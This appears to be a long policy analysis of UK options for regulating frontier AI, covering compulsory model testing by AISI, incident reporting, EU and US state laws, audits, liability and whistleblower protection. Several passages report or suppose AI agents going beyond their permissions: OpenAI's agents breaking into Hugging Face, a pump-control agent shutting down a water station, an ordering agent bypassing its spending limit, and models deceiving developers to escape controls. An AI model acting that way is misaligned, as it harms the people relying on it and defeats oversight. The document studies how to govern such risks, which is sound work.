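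A law that proves unnecessary is also easier to undo than the release of an open model, whose weights nobody can recall. Parliament can weaken the law, even if regulators are hard to abolish in practice.

### When the evidence of failure stays hidden

If lawmakers wait for proof that voluntary testing has failed, much of that proof may not appear. Companies do not have to disclose that they refused AISI access to a model, and AISI has its own reasons to keep quiet. If AISI gets access but runs out of time to finish its tests, the public may learn only that it tested the model.

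Incidents are even easier to miss, as OpenAI's late discovery of the Hugging Face break-in showed. The members of Congress objected to relying on "self-selected public reporting of incidents of concern". Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups made the same point to the Senate about audits, arguing that companies set the limits of voluntary transparency.

A calculation shows how little comfort a quiet year should give. Suppose a minister thinks the voluntary system is equally likely to be working or failing. If it is failing, there is a 30 per cent chance that some public sign will appear within a year. If it is working, there is a 5 per cent chance of a misleading sign. After a year with no sign at all, the chance that the system is failing has dropped only from 50 to 42 per cent:

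(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 0.42

Now suppose that companies have to report incidents and refusals, and that these reports would reveal a failing system 90 per cent of the time. The same quiet year would then lower the probability that the system is failing to just under 10 per cent. Reporting therefore helps defenders of voluntary testing as well as its critics, because without it the defenders can't show that the system works.

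A badly designed trigger for legislation could make companies more secretive. If ministers promised to legislate after, say, three serious incidents, each company would have a reason not to disclose the third, and companies that searched their old records, as Anthropic did in July, would look the most dangerous. A trigger should therefore count incidents that companies conceal or report late, and exclude those they disclose promptly.

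## Compulsory model access and incident reporting

A government that wanted better evidence about frontier AI could pass two fairly modest laws, one requiring developers to hand over models for testing and the other requiring them to report dangerous incidents. Neither would let ministers block a release. The European Union has a version of both in its AI Act, a general law on AI adopted in 2024. Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which Parliament had not passed by early December 2026, contains a much narrower clause about AI incidents.

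### How the European access power works

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, those powerful enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU). Under Article 55, they must test these models, including by attacking them, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

Suppose Halden, the imaginary developer that declined a British test, sells its new model in Europe. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, suspects the model is unusually good at writing malware. It can begin with an informal "structured dialogue" about Halden's own tests and safeguards. Under Article 91, the Commission can then demand the documents the Act requires Halden to keep, and any other information it needs to check whether Halden is complying.

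If the documents aren't enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model, using its own staff or independent experts it appoints. The Office can also open an evaluation to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the scientific panel that advises it. Halden would have to provide access through a programming interface or other technical means, which can include source code. If it refused or gave misleading information, the Commission could fine it under Article 101.

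An evaluation under Article 92 is closer to an investigation than to AISI's testing. AISI tries to test each important model before launch, whereas the AI Office needs a reason to open an evaluation, and many models could reach the market without being evaluated. If Britain copied Article 92 and let its voluntary agreements lapse, it might have less testing than it does now.

The Commission has been able to enforce these provisions only since 2 August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. Four months is too short to show whether testers get better access when the law requires it than when developers volunteer it, so British ministers can learn more from how the Act is drafted than from its results.

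### Which developers to cover

The European law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train it. For most language models, a standard estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations and falls just below the line. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, almost four times the threshold.

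A developer can work out its training compute before training starts, so it doesn't need test results to know whether the law applies. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and Llama 3.1 is still above the threshold although other models are now far stronger. To allow for errors, the EU lets a developer argue that its model does not deserve the systemic-risk label, and the Commission can apply the label to a model under the threshold.

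A revenue threshold would spare small firms, but a new laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a frontier model before it sells anything. Ministers could instead name the companies, as they can designate suppliers under the telecoms law that followed the Huawei inspections. That would be simple while only a handful of companies train frontier models, but a newcomer would escape until ministers noticed it, and companies would lobby to stay off the list. A compute threshold set in regulations, with a power to add particular models below it, seems the best of these options.

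### When testers get the model, and what they get

The AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the compute threshold, so officials may know about a model well before they have a clear right to examine it. The law would have been very hard to apply to the research prototype that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never intended to sell it.

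A British law could instead apply from the day a developer starts using a model internally, or from the end of a large training run. It would then cover the stage at which the worst incidents of 2026 happened, but also many prototypes that developers abandon within weeks. It would therefore make sense to require a short notice for each model and let officials choose which to test.

The law should also specify what developers must hand over. "Access to the model" could mean a filtered version behind an ordinary login, and even the AI Act's reference to source code does not clearly include a helpful-only version, which never refuses requests. The law could list what AISI already asks for, such as a helpful-only version and control over the filters.

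The EU sets the length of access separately in each request. Suppose that Britain instead required every developer to supply a model at least 30 days before release. A company that finished its model on 1 March could not launch until 31 March, even if the testers found nothing. A minimum access period would therefore also give the government a small power to delay releases. Parliament could avoid this by letting companies launch while testing continued, but AISI would then often report too late for anyone to fix flaws before release. A fixed delay is probably worth accepting if it is short and the same for every developer, since no company would fall behind a rival that skipped the test.

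### Secrets, and the price of refusing

Developers worry that testers will leak trade secrets or that someone will steal the model from the testers. Testers can reduce these risks by working on the developer's own servers, so that the weights never leave the company, but the developer would have to agree not to log the testers' questions. EU officials have a legal duty to keep business secrets and source code confidential, and a British law could make it a crime for a tester to disclose them. That law should still protect AISI's right to publish its conclusions, because otherwise a company could treat an embarrassing result as a secret.

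AISI would also want to share what it learned with its American counterpart. The government's cyber bill would limit international information sharing to countries in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance that includes the United States, so a similar limit in an access law would still allow joint tests.

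The maximum European fine for refusing access is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, that is €1.5 billion. Suppose complying would cost the company €300 million by delaying a launch. If it cared only about money, it would refuse if it thought the chance of the maximum fine was below 20 per cent. A start-up with no revenue would risk only €15 million, which might be less than it spends on computing in a week. A penalty that grew every day until the company complied would be harder to treat as a normal business cost.

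Companies might also respond by launching later in Britain. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI finding that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK and 11 per cent in the EU, compared with the United States. She blames regulatory friction. But Britain had no law on frontier models, so its 7 per cent must have other causes, such as data protection rules or the companies' own priorities. If the EU's additional laws explained the whole difference between the two figures, they would account for about four releases in a hundred.

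A loss on that scale would weaken the case for a law but not defeat it. In the earlier illustration, in which better access and responses to findings saved £34 million per release, the saving would fall to about £31 million if 4 per cent of releases avoided Britain, and to £16 million if a fifth did. The European figure may rise now that the Commission can impose fines, so British ministers should watch it before they settle the details of their own law.

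### Whether AISI should hold the power

AISI is the obvious candidate to oversee compulsory model access. Its staff know which version of a model to ask for and would notice if a company sent a weaker one. A new body would need years to build the same skills and would have to recruit from the same small group of people.

But compulsion could end the informal help that developers now give AISI's testers, and the risk would be greater if AISI itself could punish developers. An engineer can now tell a tester that a filter is badly designed without exposing the company to a fine.

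AISI's position inside the Cabinet Office is another difficulty, because the ministers who would oversee its decisions on fines also want developers to build data centres and supply public services. A regulator at arm's length from government would be better placed to penalise those developers.

Britain already separates technical advice from enforcement in telecoms. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the security duties on network operators, while the National Cyber Security Centre advises on the technology. An AI law could do the same, with AISI running the tests and Ofcom or a new regulator issuing legal notices if a developer refused access.

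Separating testing from enforcement would not fully protect AISI's relationships with developers, who would know that the testers could report them to the regulator. The law could help by limiting what AISI passes on. AISI might report refusals, missed deadlines and serious flaws that a company had left unfixed at launch, but not an engineer's candid remarks. In the EU, by contrast, the AI Office both examines models and supports enforcement. If developers become noticeably more guarded with the AI Office than with AISI, that will be good evidence for keeping the roles apart.

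On balance, a separate regulator looks better, provided that it uses its power mainly when agreement fails. Most tests could continue by agreement, as they do now. A legal duty might help a willing company, since its executives could tell impatient investors that the test was compulsory for their rivals too.

Lord Tarassenko tried to use the cyber bill to strengthen AISI. According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, his amendments 12, 85 and 86 all concerned statutory powers for the institute, and the arguments for them drew on the Hugging Face attack and similar cases that Anthropic then found. The amendments had not given AISI any such powers by 18 November, when the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of statutory access to models among the ten gaps it had identified. The government's own AI amendment, tabled in October, dealt with incidents instead.

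Another peer, Lord Birt, thought the bill was too narrow because it covered only 12 sectors of national infrastructure. He wanted a single Office for Cyber Resilience that could recommend extending the rules to new sectors. The government rejected the idea of a single regulator, Mondaq reports. The office would have supervised the organisations that attackers target, so Parliament would still have had to decide who supervised the companies that build AI models.

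### The AI clause in the cyber bill

Ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 12 November 2025 to update the 2018 rules on the security of essential services. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the Lords in July 2026 that those rules are "a targeted security intervention". The rules cover operators in energy, health, transport, drinking water and digital infrastructure, and some digital service providers. The bill would add larger data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, among others. It would not cover a bank's chatbot or a new frontier model simply because it is AI.

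The government decided to address AI in the bill after the summer's incidents. On 12 October it said it would explore ways to strengthen the bill and to have organisations identify and report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). The next day, Collins (2026) reported in *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* that Kanishka Narayan wanted more action on unauthorised activity by AI agents. The amendment followed on 19 October. Its stated purpose was to help the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. The government would set out the details in secondary legislation after consulting industry.

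Smith reads the clause far more broadly. She argues that it would let the government regulate AI companies anywhere in the world, with wide discretion to inspect them, test their platforms and require them to test their own models. She writes that if an energy company used a model, the bill could cover the model's developer as a "critical supplier", and ministers could then sanction the developer for not complying.

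Parts of this are plausible. The bill as introduced had clauses on powers to require information and on financial penalties (UK Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes*, 2025). It would also let regulators designate critical suppliers, which would then have to meet security standards (Hunton, *Draft UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill Enters UK Parliament*, 2025). A developer whose model ran a large part of the electricity grid might well be designated. The details will come in regulations, so MPs had to vote on a clause without knowing exactly how ministers would use it.

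But a regulator would first have to designate the developer as a critical supplier and show why it was critical. This would be difficult if an energy company had downloaded an open-weight model without any contract. Because designation would concern the security of an essential service, it would not obviously entitle AISI to test a model that no such service used, such as an unreleased model, which has no customers.

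The wording of the clause also favours a narrower reading. According to Miller's LBC opinion article, *Cyber security*, it lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. The power therefore applies only after something has gone wrong. When the MP Chi Onwurah asked in the Commons what kind of case it would cover, the minister suggested that he might need to answer by letter. If the government had planned a worldwide inspection regime, he would probably have had an example ready.

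Ministers therefore appear to have sought a power to investigate certain incidents, mainly in essential services, which they could extend through regulations. Smith is right that the scope for extending it deserves scrutiny. She expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to scrutinise it, but MPs later debated the clause after the Lords had added it. Before the government tabled the amendment, the Ada Lovelace Institute had objected that the plans put no obligation on developers, and this criticism still looks largely correct.

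### An agent at a water company

Suppose a water company uses an AI agent to control its pumps, and the agent runs on a frontier model that the company rents from a developer. The agent works around a limit on its permissions and shuts down a pumping station, leaving 60,000 homes without water for most of the day.

The water company clearly has to report this under the bill. It must notify its regulator and the NCSC within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, and a fuller report is due within 72 hours. If its staff noticed at once, the deadlines are 3 am on Wednesday and 3 am on Friday. The AI clause also seems to apply, because the company lost control of an agent, and the government could ask how it happened.

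The company may not be able to answer. It can see which commands the agent sent, but only the developer knows whether the model had behaved this way in training or whether other customers have had the same problem. The developer may have no duty to report anything. Even if a regulator had designated it a critical supplier, it could argue that it had no incident to report, because its own computers were working normally that night. The government would then get the most useful evidence only if the regulations allowed ministers to use their new power to ask the developer for it, and ministers did so.

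The report might also go to people who can't do much with it, such as a water regulator that may never have investigated an AI agent. PauseAI UK (2026), a campaign group, told MPs in January that nothing in the bill required anyone to share such reports with AISI. In February the shadow minister Ben Spencer moved an amendment, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026), that would have made new kinds of failure by machine-learning systems a factor in deciding whether an incident was significant. It expressly included failures that were stopped before they caused harm. But it covered only failures "not previously observed in the relevant sector", so a second water company whose agent went rogue in the same way might not have had to report it.

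If an engineer instead saw the agent preparing to shut down the pumping station and stopped it with ten seconds to spare, nobody would lose water. This would be a near miss, and it would provide almost as much information as the outage. The same model, with the same weakness, may be running at other water companies that night.

The company probably wouldn't have to report it. UK Parliament's list of amendments from Baroness Neville-Jones explains that the bill's definition of an "incident" includes events that are merely capable of causing harm. But the duty to notify depends on how likely a significant effect is, and harm was no longer likely once the engineer had stopped the agent. *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) reports that the government broadened the reporting test in September by widening the data that companies must consider, so a borderline case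 might now count, though a company that didn't want to report it would still have a good argument.

The result could be different if the agent had nearly shut down a large data centre, since the definition of a data centre incident covers one that "could have had" a significant impact. Baroness Neville-Jones wanted to delete those words to narrow the duty. It would be more sensible to extend them to water companies, at least when an AI agent causes the incident, because a fault in one widely used model could affect many services at once.

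Miller describes a case of this kind at his own firm, HelmGuard. One of its agents tried to fetch secrets from live systems, and the firm's defences stopped it. He points out that such a near miss is "reported voluntarily, if at all". He adds that a company cannot lose oversight it never had, so a business that never watched its agents might fall outside the clause. HelmGuard is a security firm, so he has a commercial interest in more monitoring. His point about the wording is still good, and ministers could fix the problem by writing the regulations to cover agents that nobody ever supervised.

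### A duty on the developers themselves

Even if the cyber bill worked perfectly, it would not cover the main incidents of 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from OpenAI's own test environment, and neither company operates an essential British service such as water supply. To learn about such events reliably, the government would need to give developers a separate duty to report incidents, including those that occur during training, testing and internal use.

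Existing laws abroad are an imperfect model for compulsory incident reporting because they would leave many near misses unreported. The EU requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but it defines these by actual harm, such as a death or a serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but three of its four categories of incident also require harm to have occurred.

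A law that covered every near miss would instead produce more reports than officials could read. Anthropic found one affected run in about 23,500 when it searched its records. At that rate, a developer that made a billion comparable runs in a year would have about 43,000 cases to report. Most runs are much less risky than Anthropic's cyber tests, so the real number would be lower, but the law would still need to separate serious cases from lesser ones. It could require prompt reports when an agent reaches a system it had no permission to use, obtains credentials nobody gave it or hides its actions from its supervisors. Developers could report lesser cases in a quarterly summary.

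A 24-hour deadline would suit serious incidents if the first report could be short and uncertain. A company could then no longer wait until its investigation ended to report, as OpenAI did after the Medicare breach. To speed up the discovery of incidents too, the law would have to make developers monitor their riskiest runs and keep the records long enough to search them.

Companies would also need a reason not to ignore incidents. A developer that reports an incident promptly should not be fined merely because it happened, but developers could still be fined for concealing one. Aviation has a similar system, in which pilots and airlines must report many kinds of dangerous event and investigators use the reports mainly to prevent accidents. AI developers have more to fear from publicity than pilots do, so the law might let the regulator publish the lessons first and name the company later.

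Andy Burnham seems to agree with the aim. On 30 November he called for developers to report incidents promptly and disclose risks to governments and the public, according to Nation.Cymru's *Plaid Cymru MP urges Burnham to push for global AI safeguards*. But he proposed pursuing this through Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. An international agreement would cover more companies, but a British duty could start sooner, and little would be lost if the agreement later replaced it.

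### When the government knows and cannot act

Suppose both laws are in force. AISI finds that Halden's next model attacks systems outside its permitted scope, and Halden reports that one of its agents did the same during training. Halden has met every duty under these laws and can still launch the model on Friday.

Ministers could publish a warning and advise hospitals not to buy the model. They might also be able to act through its customers. In August the government proposed a power to give essential services binding directions about risky vendors, including bans on buying a supplier's products, according to IT Pro's *UK gov floats new essential services measures*. The proposal was aimed mainly at companies with links to hostile states, and using it against an American developer over a failed test would stretch that purpose. If ministers did use it, the water company would have to find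 another model, but everyone else, including anyone planning to attack it, could keep using Halden's.

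## Disclosure duties, independent audits and liability

American states have begun to regulate frontier developers but still leave the release decision to them. California and New York have passed laws that require developers to publish how they manage severe risks, and Illinois will also require them to hire an independent auditor. Britain has no such law. A British business that loses money because of an AI model can sue, but it would often fail to recover its loss. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee called for better routes to redress and a legal duty on developers to prevent harm.

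### What developers must publish

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the European threshold. The law's heavier duties apply to "large frontier developers", which have annual revenue above $500 million, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. With each new model, they must also publish a transparency report that gives its release date, intended uses and restrictions, the results of the company's risk assessments, and the role of any outside evaluators. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that companies post these documents on their own websites, whereas European law requires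 them to report to regulators. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* explains that SB 53 starts with disclosure so that lawmakers can use what it reveals to write better rules later.

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended one, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, on 27 March 2026. The amendments adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 per cent, from $10 million to $1 million for a first offence and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat offences, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Lawmakers also dropped third-party audits and whistleblower protections from earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

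| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

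The penalties are small for companies of this size. For a developer with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $3 million penalty is 0.006 per cent of revenue. The European maximum of 3 per cent would be 500 times as much.

Still, these laws can turn a company's promise into a legal duty. In California and Illinois, a large developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty. But it may change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Such a law would have held Anthropic to its pledge to pause development, but only until the company changed its policy in February 2026.

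Outsiders can learn little from the early record of compliance. Large developers already published system cards before SB 53, so most had to change little to meet its publication duty. California keeps incident reports out of its public records, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. Nobody outside the state government and the companies can therefore tell how many incidents developers have reported, or whether they did so on time.

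OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. Most of SB 53's incident categories require actual harm, a limit that lawmakers added late to some of them, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The Illinois law has similar categories. It covers stolen model weights or loss of control if someone is hurt, and any catastrophe that kills or injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if this increases the risk of catastrophe and the test was not designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents injured nobody, so only the deception clause could apply, and the company's lawyers could argue that it did not.

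### An audit in Illinois, step by step

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. Halden, the imaginary developer from earlier sections, would have to do so if it grew large enough for the Act to cover it.

Halden chooses and pays the auditor, which must have experience working with specialists in frontier model safety. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and Halden may not make the fee depend on the audit's result.

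The auditor can see all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what Halden has published. To protect its secrets, Halden can require the auditor to read documents at Halden's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

The auditor then judges whether Halden has "substantially complied" with the part of the Act that deals with frameworks and transparency reports. This tests whether Halden follows its own rules, but is little evidence that the rules are good enough. If Halden's framework sets a very high threshold for danger, Halden can pass the audit with a dangerous model. The duty to report incidents is in a different part of the Act, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether Halden reported them on time.

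The auditor's report must describe any serious departures from the rules, assess Halden's internal controls and recommend improvements. Halden has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. Halden makes the redactions itself but must explain them. The Act entitles officials only to a redacted version, even if they ask for more, although Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as providing the audit report to the state.

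If the audit report is unfavorable, the Act does not require Halden to fix anything or delay a launch. The attorney general can sue for a penalty, but members of the public can't sue under the Act. Halden may also lose customers who read the summary. Cooley warns developers that an audit could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in court, and that risk gives Halden a good reason to prefer a lenient auditor.

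### Whether a paid auditor will be strict

Suppose an auditor earns £2 million a year from Halden and hopes to keep it as a client for five years. If a harsh report would raise the chance of losing Halden by 30 percentage points, its expected cost to the auditor would be about £3 million. If a lenient report had a 5 per cent chance of being exposed, and the auditor would then lose £20 million of other business, its expected cost would be £1 million. An auditor that cared only about money would be lenient. If officials rechecked enough audits to raise the chance of exposure to 20 per cent, the expected cost of leniency would rise to £4 million, and the auditor would do better to be honest.

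Evidence from pollution control suggests that auditors report more accurately when they do not depend on the companies they audit for work. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. The economist Esther Duflo and her colleagues ran a two-year experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor instead. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The assigned auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. However, a pollution reading is much easier to recheck than a judgement about catastrophic risk, so the same changes might achieve less in AI.

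Illinois already charges large developers a share of the cost of administering the Act. It could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself. A British law could provide for both from the start, with AISI rechecking a sample of the technical findings.

The Illinois rule on conflicts of interest may also have a gap. An auditor that owns shares in Halden clearly has a "financial interest", but one that sells products with Halden may not. For instance, Accenture owns Faculty and runs a joint business group with Anthropic, so a court might have to decide whether Faculty could audit Anthropic.

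California has written broader rules. On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, and SB 813, which sets up a system for recognising expert AI auditors, CIO Dive reported. According to a summary CalMatters published in June, before the signing, AB 1405 would bar an audit if a business relationship could reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's independence, and would bar auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it. The state could remove an auditor who broke the rules from the registry.

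SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations" and procedures for suspending them. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets developers pay these organisations at market rates but doesn't require them to hire one. An earlier version would have created a commission to write minimum and more demanding standards, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law requires the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups.

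The lack of agreed standards was also the main objection to AB 1405. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a hearing that the bill was "premature" and that a registry without clear standards would lead to audits of questionable quality. She was right that clear standards were lacking, but that is a better reason to write them soon than to leave auditors unregistered.

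The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for outside auditors. AP reported that it covers internal controls and a board committee too. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. The whole accord is shorter than the audit clause of the Illinois Act, so it has little room for rules on conflicts of interest, access or publication. Its advantage is that companies can hire auditors now, while the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. But a company that dislikes its auditor's findings can hire another auditor or leave the accord.

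### A wholesaler tries to recover its losses

Some proposals would reward audited companies with protection from lawsuits. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) calls this the "carrot", in contrast to the "stick" of ordinary liability. In Weil, Arnold and Bullock's (2025) comments to a California working group on AI, Weil and Arnold call such protection a risky bet while nobody knows how large the risks are or which precautions work. SB 813 takes a sensible middle course by treating an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence in a claim for harm.

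In Britain, the value of that protection would depend on how easily someone could win such a claim. In negligence, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care and so caused the loss. Under strict liability, the defendant is liable even if it was careful. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice, issued a statement in 2026 on how English law would apply to AI. Mondaq's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Publishes Final Legal Statement On Liability For AI Harms* reports the taskforce's general view that existing law is well equipped for such cases, though the statement isn't binding.

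Suppose a food wholesaler in Hull rents an ordering agent from a small software firm, and the agent runs on Halden's model. One night the agent bypasses its spending limit, buys a warehouse full of fresh fish and cancels the wholesaler's regular deliveries, costing the company £2.4 million.

It would start with its contract. The taskforce expects contracts to settle most disputes of this kind, and this one limits the software firm's liability to a year's fees (£18,000). A court might strike out the limit as unreasonable, but the firm has only 12 staff and probably couldn't pay £2.4 million. It may not be able to recover the money from Halden either. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group, argues that frontier developers use their contracts to shift liability to smaller companies that can do little to test or fix the model.

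The wholesaler has no contract with Halden, so it would have to sue in negligence. Its first difficulty is that its loss is purely financial. English courts seldom award damages in negligence for such losses unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant, and Halden has never heard of the wholesaler.

Next, the wholesaler would have to prove that Halden was careless. The evidence is in Halden's training records and test results. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that keeping this kind of information secret makes it hard to establish who should be liable. A court can order Halden to hand over documents, but the wholesaler would still have to pay experts to find the important ones and explain them.

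The wholesaler would then have to prove that Halden's carelessness caused the loss. The taskforce thinks the usual test, whether the loss would have happened "but for" that carelessness, should generally work. Halden would blame the software firm's instructions, and the wholesaler for giving the agent access to its accounts. Suppose the wholesaler's expert shows that a safeguard Halden left out would have prevented 40 per cent of failures like this one. A civil court normally requires a probability above 50 per cent, so the wholesaler would get nothing. At 60 per cent, it could recover the full £2.4 million.

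Current strict liability rules wouldn't help the wholesaler. In the taskforce's view, they apply only when the AI is part of a physical product, and they cover death, injury and damage to private property. The wholesaler's ordering agent is software, and the loss is commercial.

The wholesaler's lawyers might put its chances at 50 per cent each on duty and carelessness, and 40 per cent on cause. If these are independent, its chance of winning is 10 per cent and the claim is worth £240,000 on average. A trial with technical experts could easily cost more than that, and a losing claimant in England usually has to pay much of the other side's costs, so the wholesaler would be wise not to sue.

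The claim would be even weaker if a criminal had used Halden's model to attack the wholesaler. The taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for such misuse except in narrow cases, such as when the model was obviously dangerous. The wholesaler also might not know which model the criminal used.

A business that won its claim against Halden might still recover little if many others won too. If the same fault cost 3,000 businesses £2.4 million each, their losses would total £7.2 billion. With £500 million in assets and insurance, Halden could pay each of them about £167,000, or 7p in the pound.

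### Stricter liability and a duty to prevent harm

The Future of Life Institute has published a model bill that would make developers of the most powerful systems strictly liable for catastrophic harm, as the law already does for some extremely hazardous activities. Claimants would no longer have to find evidence of carelessness in a company's private records, but they would still have to prove that the system caused the harm. The wholesaler would benefit only if its loss was part of a catastrophe. A US House Democrat released a draft bill in October 2026 to make it easier to sue AI developers for damages (Grande, 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

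Parliament could do more for claimants like the wholesaler by shifting the burden of proof. If Halden had failed to keep proper safety records, for example, a court could presume that it had been careless unless Halden showed otherwise. Kierans and colleagues propose systematic safety documentation, drawing on nuclear energy, aviation software and healthcare. This would also help honest developers prove that they had taken care.

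Weil and Arnold also argue that liability suits uncertainty, partly because officials do not have to know in advance which safeguards work. A company that expects to pay for harm has a reason to find out. Compulsory insurance could provide more money for victims, and an insurer might demand better safeguards before it covered a company. But Weil and Arnold (2025) point out that insurance will probably not work without liability, because a company that never has to pay for harm has little to insure. Insurers would also have to set premiums for catastrophes that have never happened.

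The scheme from Americans for Responsible Innovation includes a no-fault fund, the "net", which would pay victims without a lawsuit. This would be the quickest way to compensate the wholesaler. But if every developer paid the same levy, careful developers would subsidize careless ones.

A public body could enforce a general duty to prevent harm before anyone had suffered a loss. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September 2026 that current law puts most of the burden on organisations that use AI and too little on those that build it, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee wanted everyone in the supply chain to take steps to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, with duties depending on their role and the seriousness of the risk, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new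 AI safety law*. The Commons business committee's proposed duty would fall on developers.

Under such a duty, an inspector could have objected to OpenAI's poorly monitored hacking tests before the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas a claim for damages could begin only afterwards.

Nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, so an absolute duty to prevent harm would amount to a ban. British workplace safety law has a more practical standard, which requires employers to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable". Even that would be hard to apply until ministers decided how much risk is acceptable, and a vague duty might worry careful companies more than reckless ones. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of a definition of acceptable risk as the first of the ten gaps it identified.

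### Evidence from inside the company

An employee may be the only person who can tell officials that a published risk assessment is false or point an auditor to the right file, and the same evidence could decide a lawsuit. The Society for Computers and Law reports that former employees told the Commons committee that commercial pressure, contracts and the risk of losing money discourage staff from speaking up.

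Illinois protects staff who reasonably believe that their company has broken the Act or is creating a serious danger to the public. Large developers must also let them report concerns anonymously inside the company, tell them each month what the company has done in response, and share the reports with directors every quarter, except that a director accused in a report doesn't receive it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that employees can also use the attorney general's hotline. In California, covered employees can sue a company that punishes them, according to Wilson Sonsini.

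The main protection in Illinois covers only employees whose job involves the risk of serious incidents. An engineer who happens to find a fault while training a model would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The Act also protects reports only to state or federal authorities and to certain people inside the company. It would not protect an employee who warned AISI or spoke to an outside evaluator. Speaking to an outside evaluator was the issue in the disputed OpenAI dismissals of October.

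AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends protecting anyone who reasonably believes what they report, and gives staff of evaluation organisations as an example of others a law could cover. In the same comments to the California working group, Bullock and Arnold recommend protecting warnings about public safety even if nobody has broken a law. This is especially important in Britain, where frontier developers have few specific duties to break. A British law could name AISI as a body to which staff may report in confidence, and void any contract term that stops them from doing so. A confidential channel would also limit the damage if an employee was mistaken or revealed a trade secret.

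### What these laws cost and where they stop working

Halden can publish a framework and host an auditor without delaying a launch, so these duties should be much less burdensome than a compulsory wait before every release. A company can also revise its framework as its models change, without waiting for a new Act. Britain could save developers some work by accepting the audits they need in Illinois anyway. Illinois plans something similar for federal rules at least as strict as its own. But if Britain accepted those audits, its officials would depend on auditors the developers had chosen, and would need to recheck some of the work.

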